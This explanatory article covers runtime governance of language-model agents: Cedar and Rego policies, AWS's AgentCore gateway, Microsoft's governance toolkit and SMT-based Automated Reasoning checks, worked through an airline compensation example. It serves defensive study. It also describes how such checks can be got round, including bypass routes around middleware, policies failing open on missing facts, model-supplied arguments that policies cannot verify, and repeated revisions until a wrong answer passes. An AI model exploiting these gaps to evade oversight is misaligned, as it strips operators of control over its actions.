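# Checking Language-Model Agents Against Encoded Rules at Runtime

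## What does it mean to pair a language model with a rule engine?

A large language model is a program that generates text piece by piece, following patterns learned from a very large body of writing. When developers connect such a model to outside functions, so that its output can issue a refund or change a booking, they call the result an agent. A tool call is a structured request from the agent that names a function and supplies named arguments, such as a booking number and an amount.

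Companies that let agents act have rules about what the agents may do, and some of those rules are law. The simplest way to apply them is to write them into the model's instructions. The model often follows them, but its output can vary from one run to the next, and Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* that telling a model about a restriction does not guarantee compliance. The alternative is to give the decision to a separate program, the checker, which tests each action the model proposes against rules encoded in advance. The same rules and facts always give the same verdict, however persuasive the model's reasons may be, but the verdict can only be as good as the rules and facts that reach the checker.

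### A claim for a cancelled flight

An airline might use a language-model agent to handle compensation claims. The agent reads passengers' messages, looks up bookings and can call a payment function. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 261/2004* (2004) governs these claims in the European Union. In simplified form, it requires an airline that cancels a flight to compensate each passenger unless it gave notice at least two weeks before departure or the cause was "extraordinary circumstances". The amount is €250 for flights of up to 1,500 kilometres, €400 for longer flights within the EU and for other flights of up to 3,500 kilometres, and €600 for the rest.

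This is a simplification, and nobody should settle a real claim with it. The full article also exempts an airline that gave shorter notice but offered a close enough replacement flight. With between seven days and two weeks' notice, the replacement may leave up to two hours early and must arrive less than four hours late. With less than seven days' notice, the limits are one hour and two hours. Extraordinary circumstances excuse the airline only if it can prove that they caused the cancellation and that no reasonable measures would have avoided it. The airline must also prove when it told the passenger.

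The text is also about to change, though the simplified rule fits both the old and new versions. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists both the 2004 regulation and an amending regulation of 16 September 2026 as in force, but according to UnserTirol24's *Neue EU-Regeln für Flugreisende ab Oktober 2027* (2026), the amendment applies only from 23 October 2027. The joint text of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation amending Regulation (EC) No 261/2004* (2026) keeps the two-week threshold and the three amounts. It drops the more lenient of the two limits on replacement flights and adds a definition of extraordinary circumstances with an open-ended list of examples.

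For a program, the rule becomes a statement about predicates. A predicate is a named condition that is true or false of a case, and the example needs four:

`compensation_due` if `cancelled` and not `early_notice` and not `extraordinary`

Suppose the airline adds its own policy that the agent may call the payment function only if `compensation_due` is true and the amount is correct for the distance, and may reject a claim only if `compensation_due` is false.

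### From proposal to verdict

A passenger writes that the airline cancelled a flight from Lisbon to Vienna four days before departure. The model reads the message, looks up the booking and proposes a tool call that would pay €400. The software around the model intercepts the call before it reaches the payment system, so no money moves yet.

The system now assembles the facts. The flight's status, the date of the notice and the distance are in structured records. The cause of the cancellation may be recorded only in a line of an operations log about fog at one airport and a crew that had run out of permitted hours. A person or another language model has to decide whether that line makes `extraordinary` true. Deciding which predicates hold in a particular case is called fact classification, and it is usually the least mechanical step.

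Once the facts are in place, the checker applies the rules. If the log entry does not count as extraordinary, compensation is due, €400 is the right amount for the distance, and the payment goes through. If the model had proposed €600, the checker would have refused the call and returned a reason, and the model could have tried again with the correct figure. If facts are missing or contradict each other, the system can pass the claim to a person.

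Joshi and colleagues built a prototype, AgenticRei, that works this way. It intercepts every outgoing action and reduces it to a triple of who is acting, what the action is, and what it affects. An engine outside the model then looks for matching rules. It returns "permit" if a rule permits the action and "prohibit" if one forbids it. It also refuses any action that no rule permits, a setting known as default deny. When an action is refused, it does not run, and the agent receives a structured message about the violation. The system also logs the matching rule and a fingerprint of the rule files, so an auditor can later establish which version of the policy governed a decision. In preliminary measurements on a single machine, each decision took less than 10 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the time a model needs to write its proposal.

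The prototype also blocks the action when it times out or hits an internal error. This is called failing closed, as opposed to failing open, where a broken checker lets everything through. Failing closed is the natural choice when the danger is an agent that deletes records, but it suits the airline less well. The regulation makes the airline liable unless it can prove extraordinary circumstances, so a missing fact about the cause counts in the passenger's favour. A checker that fails closed, however, would withhold the money. The designer therefore has to decide what a missing fact means for each predicate.

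The idea of putting a small component between an untrusted program and whatever it could damage goes back to work for the US Air Force in the early 1970s, described in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972). This component, called a reference monitor, mediates every attempt by a person or program to reach a file or other store of information. Security engineers want it to be impossible to bypass or tamper with, and small enough to test thoroughly. A checker on tool calls has the same position and requirements, with the language model as the untrusted program. The facts it needs are harder to get, though. An operating system has its own records of which user is asking for which file, but a checker on tool calls may need facts that no operating system records, such as whether fog or bad rostering grounded a plane.

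### Rules, facts and inference

These systems' other origin is in law. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) starts from the observation that much statute law consists of definitions, and that the 1981 Act, which defines who is a British citizen, is a good example. COHUBICOL's review of the program, *The British Nationality Act as a logic program (Sergot et al. 1986)*, describes it as a proof of concept that covers parts of the Act. Under the Act's first section, a person born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect is a citizen if, at the time of the birth, the father or mother is a citizen or is settled there. That sentence has the same form as a rule in Prolog, a programming language built on logic, in which a rule states one conclusion and the conditions that suffice for it. Prolog answers a question by working backwards. It looks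 for a rule whose conclusion matches the question, then tries to establish each condition in turn, which may lead to further rules. Every chain of rules ends with facts that no rule can supply, such as where a particular person was born.

A correct verdict depends on encoded rules that match the real ones, facts that match the case, and a valid inference from the rules and facts to the verdict. Determinism helps only with the inference, and it ensures only that the same inputs give the same result, even if a bug in the engine makes that result wrong. In practice, the inference is seldom the weak point, because inference engines are general-purpose programs that many people use and test.

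Encoded rules can be wrong even when their logic is correct. Formalization, the work of turning a written policy or statute into rules that a program can evaluate, begins with choosing the right text. A programmer who looked up the flight regulation at the end of 2026 would find the amendment listed as in force and might encode it, although it would not apply for another year. If a passenger learns of a cancellation ten days ahead and accepts a replacement flight that leaves on time and arrives three hours late, the amended rules grant compensation but the rules that still apply do not. A checker using the amendment would wrongly approve this payment every time, and its log would show a valid derivation from the encoded rules.

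The facts supplied to the checker can also be wrong without causing a visible error. Suppose the airline's records show that a cancellation notice was sent twenty days before departure, but it went to a travel agency, and the passenger heard of it only in the last week. Under the regulation, the relevant date is when the passenger was informed. If the system reads the date from the record and sets `early_notice` to true, the checker will refuse a payment that the law requires. The predicate `extraordinary` is harder to set correctly, because no database field corresponds to it. Under the amended text, a strike by the airline's own staff belongs on the list only if public authorities alone can satisfy the strikers' demands, so the classification depends on what the strikers wanted. Legal theorists say a term has open texture when it has some clear cases and others that its wording does not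 settle.

An experiment on American tax law shows how the work divides between the model and the engine. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2026) used nine sections of the federal tax code and 100 invented taxpayers whose tax had to be calculated. Researchers had already translated the statutes and cases into Prolog by hand, and the engine gets every case right from those translations. Jurayj and colleagues then gave models the plain text and had them write both the rules and the facts in Prolog. With OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, 75 of the 100 programs produced the correct tax to the nearest dollar, 10 produced no usable answer, and 15 ran normally but gave a wrong amount. The engine applied the rules as mechanically as before, so the mistakes came from the Prolog the model had written.

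The programs that failed to run did little harm, because the system counted them as refusals and left those cases to a tax professional. The 15 wrong answers were the dangerous results. As a safeguard, the researchers had the same model write two programs for each case and accepted an answer only when both agreed. Wrong answers fell to 9, and the number of cases left to the professional rose to 26. Agreement evidently catches some errors, but a model can misread a provision the same way twice. Newer models may well make fewer such mistakes. However, the statutes in the collection had been edited to remove ambiguity, and the laws an airline must follow have not.

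The checker can therefore give two kinds of wrong verdict. A false acceptance allows something that the real rule forbids. For example, the checker might approve a payment for a flight grounded by a volcanic eruption, even though the airline does not owe the payment and its policy permits only payments it owes. A false refusal blocks something that the real rule permits, such as the notice to the travel agency. In both cases, the verdict is wrong because it differs from the result of applying the real rule to the real facts. No one can find these errors from the checker's log alone, since every verdict in it is correct under the encoded rules. To find them, someone has to decide a sample of cases independently and compare the results with the checker's verdicts.

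### Where a check can sit

A checker that guards only the payment function never runs when an agent rejects a claim by writing "you are not entitled to compensation" to a passenger, because the agent has not called any function. To catch a wrong rejection, the system has to test the finished answer before the passenger sees it. One method uses an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical statements can all be true together. The system translates the answer into the same predicates as the rule, then gives the solver the answer, the rule and the known facts. If the flight was cancelled with four days' notice and the cause was not extraordinary, the statement that nothing is due contradicts the rule and the facts, so the answer is wrong. If the cause is unknown, the solver finds that both the statement and its opposite could be true, so the agent should not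 have given a definite answer.

Tool calls are easier to prepare for checking than free text because they arrive as structured data. Joshi and colleagues intercept a call after the agent's software has validated the call's format, so their engine never has to interpret free text. Many systems use a policy engine at this point, which checks the call against rules written in a dedicated policy language, such as Cedar, and returns allow or deny.

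A check can also act earlier, while the model is still writing. Models produce text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and a program can block any next token that would break a fixed pattern. For example, it could ensure that the amount in a payment request is always 250, 400 or 600. But the correct amount depends on the distance, so a pattern that covers only the amount can't ensure that the model chooses the right one.

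Some rules concern more than one step. An agent may draw up a plan before it acts, for instance to rebook the passenger, cancel the old ticket and then pay. A checker can reject the plan before the first irreversible step, but without the results of steps that have not yet run. The trace, which records the agent's messages, tool calls and results in order, includes the results of completed steps. A checker needs that history to enforce a rule that the airline pays each passenger only once per cancelled flight, because a second payment looks as valid as the first on its own. If the checker consults the trace before each call, it can stop the second payment. If it reads the trace only after the agent has finished, the airline has to ask for the money back.

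## How does a policy language decide whether an agent may call a tool?

The airline could write its payment rule as `if` statements inside the payment function. Many applications control access this way, but *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) argues against it. A programmer can easily drop a "not" or nest the conditions wrongly, an auditor has to read the application's code to learn who may do what, and changing a rule means changing the program. The paper's alternative, known as policy as code, keeps the rules in separate files, written in a small language designed for them. The application sends a request to a policy engine, which uses the files to decide whether to allow it.

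Cedar is an open-source policy language developed by Amazon Web Services (AWS). It was designed for ordinary applications, in which a person asks to open or edit something, but an agent's tool call fits the same form.

### A Cedar policy for the payment function

A request to Cedar has four parts. The principal is whoever is asking, the action is what they want to do, and the resource is what they want to do it to. The context holds other details, such as the time or the arguments of a tool call. Principals and resources can have attributes, such as a booking's flight distance, and they can belong to groups, such as a team.

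Each policy starts with its effect, which is either `permit` or `forbid`. Its scope then limits the principals, actions and resources it covers, and optional conditions follow after `when` or `unless`. The airline might begin with two policies for a function that pays one passenger in whole euros:

```
permit (
  principal in Team::"claims",
  action == Action::"pay_compensation",
  resource is Booking
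);

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"pay_compensation",
  resource
)
when { context.input.amount > 600 };
```

The permit rule lets any agent in the claims team pay compensation on a booking. The forbid rule applies to everyone and blocks payments above €600, the highest amount in the regulation.

To reach a verdict, the engine evaluates each policy separately and collects those that the request satisfies, meaning that the scope matches and the conditions are true. It allows the request if the collection contains at least one permit and no forbid. In every other case it denies the request. Here are three calls from an agent in the claims team:

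| Proposed call | Permit satisfied | Forbid satisfied | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| `pay_compensation`, €400 | yes | no | allow |
| `pay_compensation`, €900 | yes | yes | deny |
| `cancel_booking` | no | no | deny |

The €900 payment fails although a permit covers it, because in Cedar a forbid always overrides a permit. The cancellation fails because Cedar denies any request that no permit covers (default deny), so the airline didn't have to foresee that the agent might try to cancel a booking.

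The airline could also have put the limit in the permit, as `when { context.input.amount <= 600 }`, and the three verdicts would be the same. But one matching permit is enough to allow a call that no forbid blocks. If someone later wrote a permit that let supervisors do anything, a supervisor's agent could pay €900. A limit in a forbid would still apply, whatever permits the airline added later.

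Cutler and colleagues used Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs, to prove that Cedar denies requests by default and that a forbid rule overrides any permit rule. The proofs cover a model of Cedar's engine. Applications run a separate program, so the team feeds random inputs to both and compares the results. This and related random testing had uncovered nearly two dozen bugs by 2024.

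The two policies still have a gap. They would let the agent pay €600 for the flight from Lisbon to Vienna, when the right amount is €400. No flight of up to 3,500 kilometres earns more than €400, so the airline might add:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"pay_compensation",
  resource
)
when { resource.distance_km <= 3500 && context.input.amount > 400 };
```

This fails when a booking has no distance attribute. Reading the missing attribute causes an error, and according to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), the engine ignores a policy that produces an error. It therefore ignores the forbid, applies the permit, and allows the €600 booking. A language that denies by default can still fail open when a fact is missing.

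Cedar has a validator that catches part of this problem before anyone uses the policy. It compares policies with a schema, a list of the application's entity types and their attributes. If the schema marks the distance as optional, the validator rejects any policy that reads it without first testing that it exists. The obvious repair is to add `resource has distance_km &&` at the start of the condition. That satisfies the validator, but the payment still goes through, because the forbid now simply doesn't apply to a booking without a distance. To fail closed, the author has to turn the condition around:

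```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"pay_compensation",
  resource
)
unless {
  resource has distance_km &&
  (resource.distance_km > 3500 || context.input.amount <= 400)
};
```

### The same rule in Rego

Open Policy Agent is an open-source policy engine with a language of its own, Rego. Open Policy Agent's documentation describes Rego as an extension of Datalog, a query language in which rules derive new facts from stored ones. Rego works on JSON, the nested text format in which most web services exchange data. The airline's first two policies could look like this:

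```
package compensation

default allow := false

allow if {
  input.action == "pay_compensation"
  "claims" in input.principal.teams
  not over_limit
}

over_limit if input.amount > 600
```

Rego reaches the same verdicts on the three calls, but the policy's author had to write what Cedar builds in. One line sets `allow` to false by default, and the condition `not over_limit` makes the limit override the permission. Cutler and colleagues criticize Rego for this, because it has no built-in notion of allowing or denying, so readers have to work out each author's conventions. Missing facts are also a hazard. If the call has no amount, `over_limit` has no value, so Rego treats `not over_limit` as true and the engine allows the call.

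In return, Rego can compute more. It has richer string matching, it can search data, and its rules can produce values other than yes or no. In an example from Open Policy Agent's language reference, a rule called `deny` collects messages that name the unacceptable value and list the acceptable ones. An agent could use such a message to correct a rejected call.

Speed is a weak reason to choose between Cedar and Rego for this job. Cutler and colleagues timed both languages on three sample applications and found Cedar's median decision 43 to 81 times faster, averaged over the sizes they tested. All three applications depend on groups inside groups, which Cedar handles natively and Rego has to search for. But in the file-sharing example, even Rego decided 99% of requests within about two milliseconds at the largest size, a negligible delay for an agent.

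### Amazon's gateway

AWS uses Cedar to check agents' tool calls in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents. The feature became generally available on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The agent sends its tool calls to a gateway, a server between the agent and the tools. Once a company attaches a policy engine to the gateway, the gateway blocks any call that no policy permits.

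The gateway receives each tool call in the format of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. With the call comes a signed token that identifies the user and may contain further claims, such as a role. In the worked example in AWS's *Policy Overview*, the user's identifier in the token becomes the principal, the name of the tool becomes the action, and the gateway is the resource. The arguments go into `context.input`, and the claims become tags on the principal. Cedar evaluates the resulting request, and the gateway forwards or refuses the call. A company can first run the engine in a log-only mode, which records the verdicts without enforcing them.

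The policy can read the call's arguments, the identity data and the current time, but it can't look anything up. For the airline, the resource is the gateway, not a booking, and AWS's *Schema constraints* rules out new entity types, so `resource.distance_km` does not exist. The policy could get the distance only from one of those arguments, which the model writes.

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* makes the same distinction using a shop that gives bulk discounts. The customer's tier comes from the token, where the model cannot alter it, while the order quantity comes from the model. A policy can refuse a quantity below 50, but it cannot check whether the customer ordered 50. Likewise, if the compensation agent misreads a booking and enters the distance as 4,000 kilometres, a policy that compares the amount with the distance will approve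 €600.

One remedy is to run ordinary code before the check. AWS's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes an interceptor, a small program that handles the request before it reaches the policy engine. In AWS's example, the interceptor looks up which tools a customer organisation may use and issues a new token with claims limited accordingly. The airline could use an interceptor to replace the distance supplied by the model with the figure from the booking system. The distance would then be as reliable as the airline's records, but somebody would have to audit the extra code outside the policy.

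The gateway also filters the list of tools before the agent proposes a call. When an agent requests the list, Cedar determines which tools the policies would block regardless of the arguments. The gateway omits those tools, so, as AWS points out, the model can't try to call them.

### Drafting policies from English

Few companies have their rules in Cedar, so AgentCore can also use a language model to draft policies from an English description. The service generates a schema from the tool descriptions, and Cedar's validator rejects any draft that refers to a tool or argument that does not exist. A solver then looks for policies that allow everything, deny everything or contain conditions that nothing could meet. The service uses any errors to correct the draft. AWS writes that this loop makes the drafts significantly more accurate, but gives no figures.

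AWS has since extended the drafting service to Dogwood, a newer language that accepts every Cedar policy and adds conditions on what the agent did earlier. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains that the service now handles a whole document by splitting it into single rules and setting aside those that Dogwood cannot express before translating any of them. The service sets aside an instruction to act always in the customer's best financial interest because it sets no condition on any particular action. It also sets aside an instruction to remove a Social Security number from a note before storing it, since the engine can refuse a call but cannot rewrite one.

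One of the post's examples is a bank's rule that agents may issue refunds only during business hours and only up to $2,500. The service correctly turned it into one permit with two conditions. Two permits with one condition each would look just as faithful to the sentence but would allow a $10,000 refund at noon, because a request needs to satisfy only one permit. Both versions are valid Cedar, so the service returns each policy next to its source sentence, and AWS leaves the document's owner to judge whether the two agree. AWS's *start_policy_generation* also advises testing generated policies in log-only mode before using them in production.

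### Microsoft's toolkit

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit can run the check inside the agent's own software. Microsoft's launch post describes Agent OS, one of the toolkit's seven packages, as a policy engine that intercepts every action before it runs. The engine carries no information over from one action to the next, and Microsoft reports that 99% of its decisions take less than 0.1 milliseconds. Developers can write the rules in Cedar, Rego or YAML, a plain format for lists and settings.

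The toolkit also accepts rules directly in program code, and these do not always combine as they would in Cedar. A short example in Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit* has one rule that allows the action `data.read` and another that denies every action. When the agent asks to read data, the result is "allowed". In Cedar, a forbid that covered every action would block the read, so getting Microsoft's result requires writing only the permit. A company that copied its rules line by line from the toolkit to Cedar could end up with an agent that can do nothing, while copying from Cedar to the toolkit could produce one that can do too much.

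The larger difference from AgentCore is where the check runs. *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, a third-party guide, notes that the toolkit enforces rules in Python middleware, which is code wrapped around the agent's actions, and not in the operating system. The project itself recommends running agents in separate containers, which isolate programs from one another. This advice fits the old requirement that nothing should be able to bypass a reference monitor, because an agent that can run its own code inside the same program might reach the payment system without passing through the wrapper. AgentCore's gateway runs outside the agent, but it too checks only the calls that go through it, so an agent with a second route to the payment system could bypass it.

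A policy language does not specify when the software should consult the policy or what information it should send. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification module addresses this with a central file that states where, when and how the agent's software evaluates policies. The module works with different agent frameworks and policy engines. The possible outcomes also vary. In Strands Agents' *Agent Governance Toolkit*, which connects the toolkit to another framework for building agents, a policy can allow a call, deny it, or "steer" the agent by returning guidance instead of just refusing.

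### What a solver can prove about policies

As policies accumulate, it becomes hard to see what they permit together. Testing helps, but each test covers only one request. Cedar's designers limited the language so that they could analyze all possible requests at once.

The method first translates a policy into a formula in which the principal, the resource and the arguments are unknowns. An SMT solver then looks for values that make the formula true. AWS gives the example of a refund policy that requires the customer's tier to be both "Gold" and "Platinum" because its author mistakenly wrote "and" instead of "or". No value satisfies both conditions, so the solver proves that the policy can never allow a refund. The same method can also expose a policy that always applies, such as a discount policy whose condition is that the quantity is at least 100 or below 100.

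To compare two sets of policies, the solver looks for a request that one set allows and the other denies. The sets are equivalent if no such request can exist. Otherwise, the solver returns values that describe one. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* gives the example of a photo-sharing application whose single policy lets people view their own photos and any public image. A developer splits it into three tidier policies, one of which forbids access to private files. The comparison shows that the new set allows less than the old one, because the forbid policy also stops owners from viewing their own private photos. When the developer removes that policy and adds an `unless` clause to the permit policy for public images, the solver proves the two sets equivalent.

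Changes that loosen a policy can be just as hard to spot. In AWS's discount example, a shop excludes limited-edition products from a discount, and someone then narrows the exclusion to orders of more than 200 units. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount it was previously denied, even though the added condition makes the edit look stricter. The analysis marks the new version as more permissive.

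AgentCore runs checks of this kind when a developer creates a policy. By default, it rejects any policy that the analyser flags, but AWS provides a setting to override this.

To make these answers reliable, Cutler and colleagues wanted a translation with three properties. First, the solver should miss no problems. Second, it should report a problem only if some possible request triggers it. Third, the question should be decidable, meaning that a procedure exists that always reaches an answer. Their team had proved the first two properties on paper by 2024, and AWS has since released proofs that a computer can check.

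Group membership is an example of how the limits on the language make this possible. Membership cannot be circular, so the claims team cannot be part of the refunds team while the refunds team is part of the claims team. Without that constraint, the solver might report a problem that arises only in such an impossible arrangement. But stating the constraint for every possible team makes the problem undecidable, and the solver may then time out or return "unknown". Cutler and colleagues noticed that any Cedar policy refers to a limited number of entities, which can be listed from its text, and that stating the constraint for those entities is enough. On their three sample applications, translating and solving a comparison took 75 milliseconds on average.

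Rego offers no comparable guarantee. Cutler and colleagues note that no procedure can decide in every case whether two Datalog programs are equivalent, so a similar analyser for Rego would be hard to build.

Even a perfect analyser can compare policies only with each other or with properties that someone has written down. In an example from AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the stated requirement limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the policy tests whether the amount is less than 500, so it refuses a refund of exactly $500. A general search for faults would miss this mistake because the policy is neither contradictory nor too broad. The solver could find it only if someone encoded the requirement again, correctly, and asked it to compare the two versions. It would then return $500 as the case where they differ.

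### What the restrictions cost

Cedar has no general loops or regular expressions (precise text patterns). Its wildcards can test that a booking code begins with certain letters, but not that the rest is exactly four digits. Fractions can have at most four decimal places. A policy can check whether a value belongs to a set or group, but it cannot search a passenger's bookings for one that meets some condition. An `unless` clause can hold an exception, but a policy cannot state that the airline must pay someone, because Cedar only decides whether to allow a call that an agent has already proposed.

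Cedar also keeps no record of earlier requests, so it cannot enforce the airline's rule against paying twice on its own. The application could keep that record and pass in a fact such as `already_paid`. The policy would then be trivial, but the logic that can go wrong would be in application code, which the solver does not check.

Dogwood removes this limit by letting conditions refer to earlier calls. Cedar's analysis tools can't handle those conditions, so a company that uses them can no longer have a solver check the whole policy set. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports that this is why AWS created a separate language instead of extending Cedar.

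## How do automated-reasoning guardrails check what a model says?

Policy engines check tool calls, so a wrong statement to a passenger needs a separate check on the written answer. Developers call a check around a model's input or output a guardrail, and AWS has sold one based on formal logic since August 2025, under the name Automated Reasoning checks. (AWS Greenlight, a newer service that applies automated reasoning to agents' actions, went into preview on 1 December 2026, as reported by Wheatley (2026), in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*.)

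A company using this service uploads its policy once, and language models turn it into logical rules. For each answer to be checked, language models translate the question and the answer into the vocabulary of those rules. An SMT solver, the only deterministic part of the process, then works out whether the answer follows.

### From a handbook to rules

The source document might be an HR handbook. The service extracts a list of variables from it, each with a type: true or false, a whole number, a decimal number, or one value from a fixed list. It also extracts rules that connect the variables, most of them in if-then form. In the example that runs through AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, three variables and one rule cover parental leave:

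```
(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)
```

This is SMT-LIB, a standard format for solvers that puts each operator before the things it applies to. In English, the rule is that an employee who is full-time and has worked for more than 12 months is eligible for parental leave.

Every variable also has a description in plain English, and AWS calls these descriptions the most important factor in translating answers accurately. If the description of `tenureMonths` is just "How long the employee has worked", a model may not turn "2 years" into 24. A better description defines the variable as complete months of continuous employment and includes an instruction to convert years to months.

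*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by the service's developers An, Bayless and colleagues, explains how their program extracts variables and rules from a document. The program splits the document into passages, and a language model translates each one. If the result is malformed, the model gets the error message and tries again. The program then merges variables that seem to mean the same thing. A 274-page document produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules, far more than most people would be willing to proofread.

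To make the proofreading easier, the service produces a fidelity report that breaks the document into single statements and links each rule and variable to the statements that support it. The report also scores, from 0 to 1, how much of the document the rules cover and how faithfully they represent it. An HR manager who can't read SMT-LIB can still see, for example, that a paragraph about part-time staff has no rule linked to it. Reviewers can also read the rules in stilted English that the service builds from templates, which avoids another step where a language model could change their meaning.

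### Four verdicts on one claim

An employee writes that they work full-time, have been with the company for 18 months and would like to know if they can take parental leave. The chatbot answers that they are eligible. The service translates this exchange into premises, which are the circumstances of the case, and a claim, which is the statement to test:

- Premises: `isFullTime = true`, `tenureMonths = 18`
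- Claim: `eligibleForParentalLeave = true`

The solver runs two tests. It first checks whether the rules, the premises and the claim can all be true together, and they can. It then replaces the claim with its negation, that the employee is not eligible, and checks again. This produces a contradiction, because the employee is full-time and 18 is more than 12, so the rule makes them eligible. The verdict is VALID because the claim is consistent with the rules and premises but its negation is not.

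Now suppose the employee has worked there for three months and the chatbot still says yes. One would expect the verdict INVALID, but the rule above doesn't produce it. It settles the case of full-time employees with more than 12 months and leaves everyone else open, so the solver finds that the claim could be true or false. A human reader assumes that the handbook means "only if", and the policy needs another rule to express that:

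```
(=> (not (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)))
    (not eligibleForParentalLeave))
```

With both rules in place, the same claim of eligibility can get four different verdicts, depending on the premises:

| Premises | Can the claim be true? | Can it be false? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| full-time, 18 months | yes | no | VALID |
| full-time, 3 months | no | yes | INVALID |
| full-time, length of service not given | yes | yes | SATISFIABLE |
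| both full-time and not full-time, 18 months | no | no | IMPOSSIBLE |

IMPOSSIBLE takes precedence over the others because anything follows from a contradiction in classical logic, so the solver could otherwise "prove" the claim from the employee's contradictory message. The contradiction may also lie in the rules. When An and colleagues had the service formalize an airline's refund policy, it encoded a broad rule that passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated get no refund. Elsewhere, the policy makes an exception for passengers who were denied boarding, but the service encoded this as a separate rule that did not limit the broad one. A question about denied boarding therefore returned IMPOSSIBLE, together with the two conflicting rules.

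For a SATISFIABLE answer, the service returns one scenario in which the claim is true and one in which it is false. An and colleagues give the example of a park that charges $50 for admission, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can buy credits at 60 cents per dollar of admission and use them for up to half the price, but this caps the discount at 25%. A 10% tax is added last. A senior with $35.40 asks about a low-season visit, and the chatbot replies that the money is not enough.

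The chatbot's answer is right if the visitor buys no credits, since the visit then costs $35.75, but wrong if the visitor buys $15 of credits for $9, which lowers the total to $35.34. Two Claude models from 2025 accepted the answer, and one of them dismissed the credits without calculating their effect. The solver found both scenarios and returned SATISFIABLE. That verdict is slightly too lenient, because the encoded rules treat the purchase as an unknown fact when the visitor can choose to make it.

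### What the application does with a verdict

According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the service only returns its findings and does not block answers, so the company's own software must decide whether to show the answer, rewrite it or ask the user for more information. An answer found INVALID can still reach the user if the developer forgets to act on that result. If an answer contains several claims, the overall result is the worst of the individual ones.

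The application can use the findings to help the model rewrite its answer. If the answer is INVALID, the application can give the model the rules the answer contradicted. If it is SATISFIABLE, the two scenarios show which condition is missing, and the model can add it ("you are eligible if you have worked here for more than 12 months"). An and colleagues tried this on policies from six businesses, and the share of VALID answers rose from 9% to 46% after three rounds of revision.

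A model given enough attempts may eventually find a wrong answer that passes. One small test allowed up to ten rounds of revision on 14 questions that human annotators had judged unanswerable from the source document. The service eventually accepted one answer, while a single language model acting as judge accepted all 14.

### What VALID does not cover

The solver can only test what the policy's variables can express. AWS gives the example of a student who claims they can hand in homework late because they have a fake doctor's note. If the policy has a variable for having a doctor's note but none for whether the note is genuine, the verdict may well be VALID. The service will probably list "fake doctor's note" as an untranslated premise, but this only helps if the application checks that list.

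The translation can also leave out claims. If the airline's chatbot writes "we owe you €400 and will pay it by Friday", and the policy has no variable for payment dates, a VALID verdict covers only the amount. The passenger will presumably rely on the date as well. A cautious application would withhold any answer with an untranslated part, although this would also block answers whose only untranslated part is irrelevant.

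The premises come from the text that the application submits, and AWS warns that the service validates this text exactly as it stands. If an employee claims 18 months of service but started last week, the service still marks the answer VALID because it follows from what the employee wrote. To get a verdict based on the employee's actual start date, the application has to include the HR record in the text.

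### Why several models translate the same answer

To catch wrong translations, the service has several language models translate each exchange independently. The solver then compares the translations by meaning rather than wording, so `tenureMonths > 12` and `not (tenureMonths <= 12)` count as the same. A translation's confidence score is the proportion of models whose versions support it.

Suppose an employee mentions two years of service and `tenureMonths` has the vague description. Two models write 24 and the third writes 2, so the version with 24 months has a confidence of 2/3. The company sets the confidence threshold, and in the setup An and colleagues describe, the default requires all three translations to match. Here they don't, so the service returns TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS with the competing versions and a scenario in which they differ. At a threshold of 0.5, the majority version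 would go to the solver.

As in the tax experiment, where one model wrote two programs for each case, agreement between translations can't reveal a misreading they share. Suppose an employee joined 18 months ago, left for most of a year and came back in the spring. The better description specifies continuous employment, so the correct figure is a few months. But "18 months" is the only number in the message, and all three models might use it. The confidence would then be 1.0 and the verdict VALID. If the error is in the rules, agreement helps even less, because even three perfect translations of the answer will be checked against the same wrong rule.

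*Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agreement among repeated translations identifies the correct ones. The study collected 950 translations of logic problems, 260 of which led the solver to the expected verdict even though they were not logically equivalent to a reference translation. This can happen when, for example, a reversed comparison sign leaves the verdict unchanged. The study then tested how well various scores separate good translations from these bad ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The solver's verdict scores 0.5 by design, since it is the same for both kinds. Agreement among five attempts scored 0.863, which makes it useful, but many wrong translations still show as much agreement as right ones.

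Singh and colleagues trained a model to judge whether a translation matches its source, and it scored 0.961. It might therefore catch some errors that a vote misses, but it is a language model and its judgments are not proofs.

### Where the 99% comes from

AWS advertised the service as having "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), and repeated the figure in the launch post, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025). Neither text names a data set or defines accuracy. A reader could easily conclude that the service recognizes 99 out of 100 correct answers.

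The developers' own evaluation shows nothing of the kind. The first version of their paper, by Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), appeared three months after the launch and reported "soundness" above 99%. In the later version, An and colleagues define soundness as

soundness = 1 − (false acceptances ÷ all decisions)

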